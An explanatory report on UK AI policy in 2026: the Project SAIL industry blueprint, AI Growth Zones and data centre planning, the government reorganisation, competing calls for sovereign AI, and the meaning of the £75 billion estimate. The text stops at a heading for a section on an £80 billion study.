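# The Project SAIL blueprint for UK leadership in AI (October 2026)

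## UK AI policy before the blueprint

Project SAIL, short for Sovereign AI Leadership, is a British industry taskforce that published a blueprint for national AI policy in October 2026. Steve Rigby, chief executive of the Rigby Group, chairs it, and senior executives at Microsoft, Cisco, BT and Nscale, a company that builds AI data centres, backed its call to action. The taskforce said the UK economy could gain £75 billion by 2035 if firms and public bodies quickly adopt AI in their ordinary work. Woollacott (2026), in *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership*, reported that the taskforce made ten recommendations to the government and called for a "Prosperity Compact", an agreement between government, business, regions and citizens, within 12 months. Bot Mutiny's *UK Datacentre Taskforce Warns of Protests* (2026), relaying a Guardian story, reported that the taskforce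 also warned ministers that public opposition could threaten the building of data centres, and asked them to let host councils keep more of the tax these sites pay.

Rigby said the aim was not to produce "another strategy document". The government already had a strategy with fifty recommendations, and had been assessing its own progress against them since the start of the year.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

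That strategy is the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published on 13 January 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had commissioned it from Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and investor, as one of his first acts in the job. In it, Clifford argued that spending money and political effort on AI carried less risk than holding back. He accepted that nobody could say what AI would look like in ten years, but judged that experts on balance expected fast progress. If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from wider use of existing AI systems, but if it continued and Britain had not invested, other countries would make the decisions that shaped British science and work.

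Thirty of Clifford's fifty recommendations concerned computing power, data, skilled people and regulation, which he called foundations. Nineteen concerned adopting AI, mostly in the public sector. The last was in a section on home-grown AI companies, where he argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", with its own national champions. Only three of the fifty directly addressed the obstacles that keep private firms from using AI, though he cited an estimate that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In those three, he advised the government to use its industrial strategy, appoint "AI Sector Champions" in key industries, and work through trade bodies and supply chains to reach smaller firms across the country.

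In his plan, Clifford used "sovereign compute" only for capacity that the public sector owns or can allocate, so that it can support research and keep critical services running if the market fails. He expected this to be the smallest part of the country's supply. Private companies would own and run other capacity in the UK, and agreements with friendly countries would give access to more abroad.

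### What the government said it had delivered

On 29 January 2026 the UK government, then under Keir Starmer, published its one-year review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions.

AI was already helping to read a third of the chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans. A new supercomputer, Isambard-AI, had been running in Bristol since July 2025. Industry partners had delivered more than a million free AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030, though the number of people trained may be lower because one person can take several courses. The government had also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, but its main phase was not due to start until April 2026. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty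 Plan* covers the government's £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, which is part of the same policy.

In a review, the UK government credited five new AI Growth Zones, areas it had chosen for data centres, with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. It also listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, so most of that money and those jobs must have been promises. The official sheet of headline figures, issued the same day as part of the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update, is clearer, giving £68 billion as the sum "pledged" since January 2025.

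AI computing capacity also grew quickly in the first year but remained far below its target. The UK government put it at 21 exaFLOPs in 2025, up from 2 the year before. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, 20 times the 2025 figure.

The review offered little on private adoption of AI, which Project SAIL would later tie to its £75 billion. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, wrote that Britain should become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The measures to support this were eight sector champions, £150 million for six AI and technology programmes, £40 million for robotics hubs and the expansion of an existing manufacturing scheme, and a larger BridgeAI. Ministers expected BridgeAI, which provides advice and funding, to reach "thousands of businesses" before the end of the Parliament. The government did not say how many firms had begun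 using AI as a result of these measures.

Outside assessments were fairly favourable. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded 38 out of 50 as "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the breadth of the programme in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) and called for a focus on delivery next.

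### Data centres and AI Growth Zones

A data centre is a building full of computers. AI data centres train models, by running enormous numbers of calculations over data until a model performs well, and run the finished models each time somebody asks a question or sets a task. Both jobs use a lot of electricity. Operators also need water, land, fast network connections and planning permission, all in the same place.

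Clifford's fourth recommendation was that the government designate AI Growth Zones, where it could bring these together faster than usual. He had in mind areas with spare energy capacity, such as post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland, where construction might also revive the local economy. By the time of the review there were five: Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England, and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

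Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy firms can all propose a site. Under the guidance in the UK government's *AI Growth Zones*, last updated in June 2025, an applicant has to show:

- at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, with either a letter from the grid operator or a credible plan to generate it on site
- written confirmation from the local water company that it can supply a site of that size
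- at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028
- planning permission, or a workable route to it by 2028
- letters of support from the local authority.

For a sense of scale, the UK government said in an April 2025 press release that 500 megawatts would power 2 million homes.

The guidance is weaker on benefits to the people who live nearby. Officials look "favourably" on a bid that offers jobs, training or investment in community facilities, but they set no minimum. Applicants must also show that they have engaged "local stakeholders", such as development corporations and local enterprise partnerships, which bring councils and businesses together. They do not have to show that residents want the site. I think this is too easily overlooked in arguments about public consent, because a council may write a letter of support for a site that the people living next to the substation have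 not agreed to.

Support for chosen zones grew considerably in late 2025. In the June guidance, officials had warned applicants that the government's power to speed up grid connections was "extremely limited". In November, ministers promised in the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) to cut the wait for power by up to five years. They planned to remove speculative projects from the connection queue and give zones priority for the freed capacity. They would also let the grid operator reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point, and were exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations.

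The UK government also intends to make electricity cheaper for data centres in some zones. Scottish wind farms at times generate more power than the grid can carry south, and managing the mismatch costs money. A large data centre near the wind farms lowers that cost by using some of the power locally, and the government plans to pass the saving on to the data centre as a discount. From April 2027 the discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Of the five zones, Lanarkshire and the North East stand to gain. The government said a 500-megawatt centre could save up to £80 million a year, which fits the Scottish rate if the centre runs at about three quarters of full power. Ministers said other billpayers would pay nothing extra.

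Planning was the other obstacle. Local councils in England decide most data centre applications, and the government complained that they treated them like any other development. It proposed to change national planning guidance so that zones carry "significant weight", and to write a National Policy Statement for data centres, which sets the policy for deciding nationally significant infrastructure projects. It set aside £4.5 million for a national team of specialists to advise councils. It also arranged for officials to refer relevant applications to ministers, who can "call in" a case and decide it themselves. The largest projects follow a separate national route that should take about 18 months, and ministers were considering whether this could be cut to 12.

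The UK government offered the areas themselves an initial sum of up to £5 million per zone for skills, local start-ups and AI adoption. It also said English councils would keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on non-domestic property, for 25 years. The £5 million is small compared with the help for operators, since a single large data centre would save more than that on electricity in one month at the top Scottish rate.

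A new AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit was to coordinate this work and serve as the single point of contact for investors. Ministers placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was also responsible for the Action Plan, but within nine months they had decided to abolish the department.

### The reorganisation of summer 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the changes on 21 July, when it was still unclear where the Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, would end up. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) settled that question the next day and set out the rest of the split:

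| Body | What it took on |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science, research and support for new technology firms |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service |

The Cabinet Office announced another change that matters for AI Growth Zones and their Delivery Unit, though its account mentioned neither. A new office, No.10 North, took over strategy for local economic growth and devolution from the housing and local government ministry, and local growth policy from the Treasury.

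The government said it ended DSIT because technology is the foundation of every industry and public service, and so should not sit in a department of its own. The Commons science and technology committee called witnesses on 15 September, among them the president of the Royal Society and the heads of the Institute for Government and the Startup Coalition. According to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the MPs planned to ask what splitting the department's duties would mean, including for AI policy.

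On 24 July the Cabinet Office set out the top tier of the new structure, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector. It is modelled on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit that reported directly to the prime minister. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and later a science minister, chairs it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet.

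Vallance reports directly to Burnham, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant. The unit is under Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and Project SAIL are different bodies, though the press calls both "the taskforce". Vallance's AI Taskforce is part of the government and has a remit from the prime minister. Rigby's Project SAIL is a group of companies and executives that can only make requests.

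Project SAIL addressed those requests to ministers in Burnham's government. The department that had run both the Action Plan and the growth zones no longer existed. Narayan and Vallance were the ministers to persuade on national AI strategy. No.10 North was now responsible for local growth, while the housing and local government ministry was still responsible for the regulations that let councils keep business rates. A compact between government, business, regions and citizens would need all of them.

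## Calls for sovereign AI in September and October 2026

Project SAIL was one of several groups making requests of Burnham's ministers in autumn 2026. Between late September and late October, technology executives, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, the government's science advisers and a trade body all asked for more "sovereign AI". The phrase broadly means a country can use, control and govern AI on its own terms, but people disagree about how much of the technology it has to own to do so. Narayan (2026) called the subject "complex and multifaceted" when writing in April to an MP who had tabled a debate on it.

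Much of the urgency came from the US government's decision in June to block foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company. British firms had started building on one of these models and lost access overnight, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, written while the block was still in force. The models also became unavailable on the big cloud services, including Amazon's. Anthropic protested that it had received little detail and had seen no evidence of a serious flaw.

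The block was temporary, but MPs on the Commons science committee concluded from it that foreign powers could remove Britain's access to key technologies. In a report on 7 July, covered in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), they warned that the government "may not be able to count on its allies" (quoted later by SC Media UK) and asked for a sovereignty strategy.

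### What sovereignty would require

An AI service depends on several layers, together called the stack: electricity, chips, data centres, models and applications. Accounts of sovereignty differ mainly over how many of these layers a country must hold itself.

The most demanding version of sovereign AI would have British companies or the British state own the models and the computers that run them. The June block is the best argument for this. If a foreign company supplies the model, that company's government can cut off access, whatever the contract says. Putting the computers in Britain does not solve the problem either. According to Computer Weekly, a British cloud company told parliamentarians that the US Cloud Act lets American authorities request data from any provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the provider holds it. The law does not oblige the provider to tell the customer.

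The obvious weakness of sovereign AI is its cost. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, said that training an advanced model costs more than £1 billion. Britain designs chips but does not make the most advanced ones. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, reported that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent. A British-owned model in a British data centre would still run on foreign chips. Another government could not easily switch off chips already installed, but it could block further deliveries. Britain might also have to accept weaker models. In his foreword to the paper, Tony Blair called failure to use the best systems "one of the greatest threats to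 sovereignty".

A cheaper approach offers some of the same protection. Alwin Magimay, head of AI at PA Consulting, told SC Media UK that businesses can achieve a good deal with domestic hosting, software that can move between suppliers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides. But Magimay called this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty", because the most capable models would remain under foreign control.

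ai@cam argued for something narrower than ownership of everything. It defined AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI "according to its own priorities", and advised ministers to ask which layers give Britain an advantage before asking whether to build a large model. National security and essential democratic processes may need domestic control. For many other uses, good partners and some capability at home will do.

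Its best example is from the pandemic, when other countries restricted exports and Britain benefited from having a vaccine manufacturer, AstraZeneca, at home. Britain did not need to make every medicine to get this benefit. Dependence on AI is more fragile than dependence on vaccines, because a supplier can instantly withdraw or alter an AI system remotely but cannot do this to vaccines it has already delivered.

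It is hard to choose which parts of AI matter most in order to control only those. At an ai@cam workshop in July 2025, participants sorted the elements of AI by their importance to sovereignty and by Britain's strength in each. Under "high criticality, weak UK position" they put computing, foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build), chip manufacturing, energy, finance for growing firms, and the public sector's ability to act as a first customer. If people who know the field produce a list that covers most of the AI stack, the narrower policy may not save much money.

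ai@cam's larger complaint was about customers. It counted about £2 billion of government commitments to AI and asked whether they added up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence", in which Britain gets temporary access to technology but builds little lasting capacity. Its answer was that Britain was not yet on course for sovereignty. The government pays for computing and research, but hospitals and departments then buy their AI from established suppliers, often foreign ones. British start-ups cannot find a large first customer at home, so they sell to overseas companies, move abroad or close. Tract, an AI platform, shut after two years, and its founders blamed a British market that was "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change".

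One failed start-up is weak evidence, and a figure for the share of public AI spending that goes abroad would have supported the argument better. But the mechanism is plausible, and the remedy is fairly cheap because the government is going to buy AI anyway. ai@cam wanted officials to consider, with each purchase, whether the money builds British capability or increases dependence.

Song and colleagues assumed that every country depends on others for AI, even those that could afford to try building it alone. They defined sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices while depending on others. They wrote that governments want control over critical systems, the capability to compete, and coherence between their regulation, industrial policy, budgets and diplomacy, but that no state can maximize all three. For example, a country that wants more autonomy in computing has to invest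 more at home, while using foreign platforms gives it more capability but less control. They argued that for each layer of the AI stack, a government should decide where to build its own strength, where partners can extend it, and where to accept dependence.

This view is attractive because it offers bargaining power. A country that supplies something others need, such as specialised models, data or technical standards, is harder to cut off, and it can keep using the best foreign systems in the meantime. The Starmer government took a similar line. In an April speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Kendall said that sovereignty was "not about isolationism" but meant fewer over-dependencies and more resilience in key national priorities. According to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, which carried the speech, she wanted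 Britain to be a "keystone" of the global AI system. Chandler (2026), in *UK Government Announces Plans to Grow National AI Infrastructure*, reported that she also promised closer work with "middle power nations" on international standards.

The events of June 2026 are a problem for this account, which Song and colleagues had published five months earlier. British firms lost access to the models even though Britain already had the kind of bargaining power the account describes. Arm, whose designs are in many of the most advanced AI chips, has its headquarters in Cambridge. The government had also signed a technology deal with the United States in September 2025 and a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic itself. ai@cam had pointed out in November 2025 that such memoranda were not binding and gave Britain little recourse if a partner failed to deliver. The Bennett School of Public Policy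 (2025), also at Cambridge, wrote more bluntly that a government that can use AI only on one supplier's terms "has rented access".

Getting better terms can also require a country to give up some of its freedom. The United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on its work with China in return for secure access to advanced American computing. Song and colleagues offer this as an example of strategic alignment, though a critic could fairly call it dependence.

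### What the £1.1 billion plan pays for

Kendall launched DSIT's £1.1 billion *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) at London Tech Week on 8 June, the month before Burnham became prime minister. It pays for chips, computers and the people who design them, but not for British AI models. By September the trade press was writing about it as a new "AI sovereignty plan", the phrase used in SC Media UK's *UK government's AI sovereignty plan impacts IT infrastructure decisions*.

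| Item | Sum |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million, including £400 million for specialised chips |
| A venture fund for AI hardware companies | up to £150 million |
| Grants, prototypes and testing for chip firms | £120 million |
| Bursaries, doctoral training and other skills | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

These items total £1.118 billion, all from the government or the state-owned British Business Bank. DSIT described the total as "public and private investment", but it is unclear which part is private. Some of the money was not new. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a UK government press release issued the same day, described £45 million of the £80 million for skills as new support.

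A start-up must show a new chip working in a real system before large customers will buy it, but it needs a customer to get the chip into one. The government offered to be that customer through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets specifications agreed beforehand. The first £150 million was for chips that run finished models, with contracts due in summer 2026, and another £250 million would follow for other specialised hardware. This is close to what ai@cam had asked for, but officials did not reserve the contracts for British firms, which they described only as "well placed to compete".

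Kendall gave security and money as the reasons. She said countries that control AI hardware "will hold the keys to the future", and the government suggested that 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar chip market in the early 2030s would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. That figure is a simple multiplication rather than a forecast, and is roughly £36 billion at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the press release. A study that DSIT commissioned and published on the same day expected the whole British semiconductor sector to earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high.

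The plan offers slow and partial protection against another block like June's. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware* noted that the supercomputer, which takes two thirds of the money, was four years away. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, will lead the venture fund. In her foreword, Kendall ruled out any attempt to "replicate every part of global supply chains", so the most advanced chips would still come from factories abroad.

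British start-ups want more computing power well before 2030. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million hours on AI chips, enough to keep about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. The government responded by doubling the amount on offer to start-ups that the fund supports. In November it also bought a stake in Fractile, one of the chip designers whose products it hopes will sell worldwide, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

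### The executives' £20 billion letter

The autumn's campaign began with a warning that included no cost estimate. On 21 September, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the founder of the government's main website feared reliance on a handful of foreign companies as AI spread through businesses and public services.

A week later, Burnham and Narayan received a much larger request in an open letter organised by Cosine, a British AI lab. It had signatories from BT, the technology companies HPE, Kainos, Telefónica Tech and Sopra Steria, and the defence firm Leonardo. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that they wanted more than £20 billion for sovereign AI over five years, a government "Sovereign AI Capability Plan" within 90 days, and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support to give companies more confidence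 to invest. They argued that AI was national infrastructure, and that countries without their own computing, models and means of buying AI would have to accept decisions made elsewhere.

Most of the money would go on computing, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. The signatories also asked for backing for British models in areas such as cyber security and science. They proposed, as a rule of thumb, that critical infrastructure should not rely on a single AI model, which seems sensible under any definition of sovereignty. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported that they also wanted changes to planning and energy policy and a fast-track procurement route for urgent national needs.

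The executives' £20 billion is about 18 times the hardware plan, but the two are not quite comparable. The £20 billion would combine public investment, co-investment with companies, and procurement guarantees, which are promises to buy. Departments would spend some of that money on AI anyway. The cost to taxpayers could be far below £20 billion or fairly close to it, depending on how ministers divided the total.

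The signatories also stood to gain, since Cosine builds AI, BT runs networks, and most of the others sell technology or services to governments. They may still be right about the risk, but their interest is a reason to want the capability plan before agreeing the budget. The list of signatories also shows how loosely people use the word "sovereign". HPE is American, Leonardo is Italian, Telefónica is Spanish and Sopra Steria is French, so the signatories almost certainly did not mean that only British-owned companies should do the work.

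### The Turing Institute and the government's advisers

George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, made a more modest case on 10 October. He told the Guardian, in an interview relayed by Stan (2026) in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, that Britain should not depend solely on systems that it cannot inspect or control, or that others could switch off. He was referring to defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare, where AI is already in use. He expected commercial as well as political pressures to interrupt access. A company can withdraw a product or raise its price without any government telling it to.

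Williamson did not name a sum. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the leading AI labs, and proposed that it build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. These would give Britain some AI that it could use without anyone's permission, but they would not replace the most capable foreign models. A firm whose product depended on one of those foreign models would still have been in difficulty in June.

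Williamson previously ran the government unit that makes devices for Britain's spy agencies. The government, the institute's main funder, had demanded a change of direction, and he had just made "national resilience" the institute's main focus.

On 19 October the government published advice that the Council for Science and Technology, its most senior science advisory body, had sent to the AI minister in July. The council defined AI sovereignty by what it should achieve. As summarised in EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, Britain needs enough influence over how AI is developed and used to meet its own goals, capture economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. By that definition, the country could be sovereign while owning very little, as long as its influence held up under pressure.

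The council warned that without action Britain would become "a high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, listed its main requests:

- a map of Britain's AI infrastructure
- a single official to coordinate decisions on investment
- stronger skills, research and access to data
- trials of British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, with continued access to the leading foreign systems.

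The council suggested setting aside time on national supercomputers for the trials, and asked ministers to consider an open-source British model that the Turing Institute had proposed.

The trials would produce the most useful evidence of all the autumn's proposals. If a British model reads scans or drafts documents nearly as well as an American one, the NHS can decide whether to accept slightly worse performance in that service in return for sovereignty. If it does much worse, ministers will know before they sign a ten-year contract. The government has taken the council's advice seriously before. In July 2025 the Council for Science and Technology's *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) made six recommendations, which DSIT cited in its hardware plan eleven months later.

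By late October, calls for sovereign AI had shifted to the Treasury. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 26 October that industry leaders wanted a comprehensive sovereign strategy. Two days later, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the trade body UKAI considered the government's approach too fragmented and wanted a unified plan in the autumn Budget.

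### Where the demands agree and conflict

None of these groups proposed cutting Britain off from foreign AI. The council wanted to keep access to leading models, Williamson objected only to depending on them "solely", and the executives asked for variety in critical systems. They also broadly agreed that the government should use its purchases to help British suppliers and that somebody should write a single plan. The coordinating official the council wanted may already exist in some form, since Burnham set up the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in the same month as the council's letter.

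The council and the executives disagreed about what should come first. The council wanted ministers to assess the country's position and decide where dependence is acceptable, presumably before any large spending. The executives put a price on the programme and asked for the plan within 90 days, which means by late December. The council's order looks better. Without a decision about which layers matter, £20 billion could go largely on data centres full of American chips running American models, leaving Britain with more computing at home but about as exposed to decisions made in Washington.

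They also focused on different layers of AI. DSIT backed chips, where Britain already has strong designers, while the executives put computing and power first and Williamson wanted small models. Each choice is defensible, but British chips would not help a hospital that lost access to its AI model, and a British model is little use without enough computing to run it. "Sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability," Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group told SC Media UK, and that applies to each layer.

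The hardest conflict is between sovereignty and fast adoption. American companies dominate the cloud services and advanced models that British businesses use, so a firm or hospital that adopts AI quickly will usually adopt American AI. Song and colleagues accept this because they think a country loses more by adopting AI slowly than by renting it from abroad. ai@cam expects these purchases to entrench the dependence that a sovereign AI policy should reduce. Project SAIL, which had "sovereign" in its name and was backed by executives from Microsoft and Cisco, among others, wanted faster adoption.

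## What the taskforce proposed in October 2026

Project SAIL wanted the Prosperity Compact for two different purposes. In a submission to ministers, which the Guardian reported on 22 October, the taskforce said a compact could earn public consent for data centres. In a statement that Woollacott quoted the next day, Rigby called for "genuine mobilization of the entire nation" to realise the £75 billion. A compact could achieve the first aim without the second, since a British firm can adopt AI that runs on computers abroad.

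This section covers the compact, the data centre proposals and Rigby's case for training. It omits the rest of the ten recommendations and does not establish who wrote and paid for the blueprint or how the taskforce gathered its evidence.

### Members, backers and what they sell

Press accounts link different companies to Project SAIL. Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, described Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco as part of the taskforce. Nscale and BT appear only among the companies whose executives backed its call to action, and an executive can endorse a report without having worked on it. The accounts are compatible, and the taskforce may well have other members.

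| Company | Reported role | Main business relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rigby Group | Its chief executive chairs the taskforce | IT equipment and services, through its subsidiary SCC |
| Microsoft | Member; executive backing | Cloud computing and AI software |
| Cisco | Member; executive backing | Networking equipment |
| Nvidia | Member | AI chips |
| Nscale | Executive backing | AI data centres |
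| BT | Executive backing | Telecoms networks |

All six companies would gain from more data centres, more AI adoption or both. Nvidia and Cisco sell data centre equipment, and Nscale builds and runs the sites. Microsoft, BT and SCC also earn money when ordinary firms and public bodies start using AI. Microsoft has the most visible stake in planning decisions. According to Bot Mutiny, it has promised to invest $30 billion (£22 billion) in AI infrastructure in the UK, has built a data centre in Acton, west London, is building another in Newport, and wants several more.

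These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and companies trying to build data centres probably know better than most what is delaying construction. But a group like this is unlikely to ask whether Britain needs as many data centres as its members hope to supply.

### The Prosperity Compact

The reported proposals suggest roughly what each of the compact's four parties would give and get. Central government would set terms for local benefit and give up some tax revenue, in the hope of faster growth. Companies would contribute money or facilities to the places where they build, and would face less opposition. Councils and mayors would have more to offer residents when supporting a project. Citizens would accept data centres near their homes in return for better local services and training.

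Citizens are the difficult party to the compact, because it is hard to see who could sign for them. In his statement, Rigby named only three parties, "government, industry, and local communities", which blurs the difference between a council and the people it represents. AI Growth Zones already have the same problem. A compact meant to earn public consent would need a way to check whether it had, such as a local vote or surveys before and after construction.

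The government's promises would also be more binding than the industry's. If ministers changed the rules on business rates, councils would have a legal right to the money, but developers could decline to follow the taskforce's "recommended" terms or make the "indicative" contribution it asked for. English councils can already sign legally binding planning agreements with developers, so the government could make at least some of the industry's promises enforceable, site by site.

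### Terms for local benefit

The most specific reported proposal is for central government to create a framework for councils and mayors. It would recommend terms for local benefit, including a developer contribution that rises with the size of the site. Bot Mutiny said this contribution would probably be money or facilities. The taskforce also wanted councils that permit data centres to keep all the business rates, but had not calculated what this would cost central government.

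The framework would add a published benchmark for community benefits to existing policy. A government spokesperson replied that local planning already deals with these benefits for most proposed developments. That leaves each council to negotiate for itself, often against a company with far more money and experience. Even the growth zones have no minimum contribution. With a benchmark, a small council would know what it could reasonably ask for, and developers would find it harder to play one area off against another.

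A benchmark can also hold payments down. Once ministers publish a recommended figure, a developer can point to it when a council asks for more, even where a site puts unusual strain on its neighbours. The effect depends largely on how high the figure is and whether the government treats it as a minimum. Size may not be the best measure, since data centres of equal size can differ a good deal in noise, water use and distance from homes.

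Wind farm developers in Britain commonly pay into funds for nearby communities, which is probably the closest existing model. But in 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a Gloucestershire council should not have counted a wind turbine developer's promised donations in favour of its application, because the money had no real connection with the use of the land. A general community fund from a data centre would probably fail the same test, so councillors could not treat it as a reason to grant permission. The company could still pay into the fund, and residents might object less as a result. Councillors could, however, consider money that dealt with the effects of the site itself, such as improvements to a road its lorries would use.

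Planning is also devolved, so a framework written by ministers in London would apply only to councils in England. Microsoft's site in Newport comes under Welsh planning policy, and of the five growth zones, two are in Wales and one is in Scotland. To get a compact covering the whole country, the taskforce would have to persuade the Welsh and Scottish governments as well.

### Training the workforce

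Rigby said the compact would also "equip our workforce with future-ready skills". On 24 September, he had already argued in *Closing the AI skills gap is an £80 billion opportunity* (Rigby, 2026) that too few businesses had the workforce to deploy AI effectively.

The £80 billion came from a study that his own side helped to produce. Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026) reported that the Rigby Foundation did the modelling with the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation. They concluded that, under their central economic scenario, comprehensive training could support a productivity rise of about 2.3 per cent across the economy by 2035. On the institute's page about the study, *Building an AI-ready workforce*, Grant (2026) gave £80 billion as an upper figure and said British workers did not yet have the skills to adopt AI and use it at scale.

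The government had reported progress towards its training target in courses delivered, but the study gives some reason to think that counting courses is not enough. According to Business Quarter, the researchers found that shallow adoption and uneven training were limiting the gains. Someone who has finished a short free course may use AI to tidy up emails while the firm works much as before. A compact could help more if employers promised to train people for particular jobs and reorganise the work around what they had learned than if they promised only more courses.

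This is probably the part of Rigby's case with the broadest benefits, because workers can take their skills to another employer or use them with another supplier's software. It would still help the backers, because a firm whose staff can use AI well is likely to buy more of it.

### How sovereign the proposals are

Three of the six companies in the table, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia, are American. If sovereign AI requires British ownership, a programme that relied on them would not count as sovereign. The UK government's Action Plan was less strict but still called for national champions, and none of the proposals described above would favour a British supplier over a foreign one.

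The House of Lords Library noted that the world's eight largest cloud companies are all based in the United States or China, and that the US Cloud Act has added to concern about American providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have responded by offering "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, with guarantees about where they hold customers' data. These guarantees are useful for some legal purposes, but they don't protect the data from the Cloud Act.

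Data centres in Britain would not have prevented the loss of access in June either. According to Tumbridge and Peake, in *What is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use*, Anthropic said it would disable the two models concerned, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. A British firm that had built its product on one of them would therefore have lost access to it wherever the data centres were.

The taskforce's name can reasonably be defended, because British models and open-weight models also need computers to run on, and a country with few data centres would struggle to use them widely in an emergency. Song and colleagues would accept dependence on American suppliers if ministers had chosen it deliberately and got something for it. How much Britain gains depends largely on who can use the new computers. A data centre that Microsoft fills with its own services adds less to British control than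 one where a British lab can rent space. Ministers could use the compact to ask operators to reserve some capacity for British start-ups and researchers.

BT was also backing a more sovereign product. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reported that BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems were backing Lumen Sovereign, a model from Cosine. Cosine said customers could run the model entirely within their own systems, without depending on foreign infrastructure. A bank that did so could keep using it through another block like June's. Cosine planned to train the model on Isambard-AI in Bristol, with computing time from the government's Sovereign AI programme. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, so training even this model would depend on hardware from an American member of Project SAIL.

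## The estimate that AI could add £75 billion by 2035

Project SAIL valued the benefits of rapid AI adoption at £75 billion. Woollacott called this an "economic boost by 2035", and Rigby called it AI's "economic potential". Either phrase could describe a gain of £75 billion a year by 2035 or a total over the years up to then. Neither makes clear whether the figure is net of what firms would spend on software and training, or what Project SAIL compared it with.

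It matters a lot whether the £75 billion is a yearly gain or a ten-year total. Suppose the benefit grows by the same amount each year from 2026 to 2035. If it reaches £75 billion a year in 2035, the gains over the ten years add up to about £410 billion. If £75 billion is the ten-year total, Britain would gain less than £14 billion in 2035, or about 0.4 per cent of the economy.

People who quote such figures often blur this distinction. The *AI Skills Report* from the CBI, a British business lobby group, cites government analysis that full adoption of AI could raise productivity by 1.5 per cent a year, worth "an estimated £47 billion annually". That sum is roughly one year's extra growth. If the economy grew 1.5 percentage points faster each year for ten years, it would end up more than £500 billion a year larger than it would otherwise have been.

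In Project SAIL's case the yearly reading is more likely, because a very similar estimate from September 2026 is almost certainly a yearly one.

### The £80 billion study

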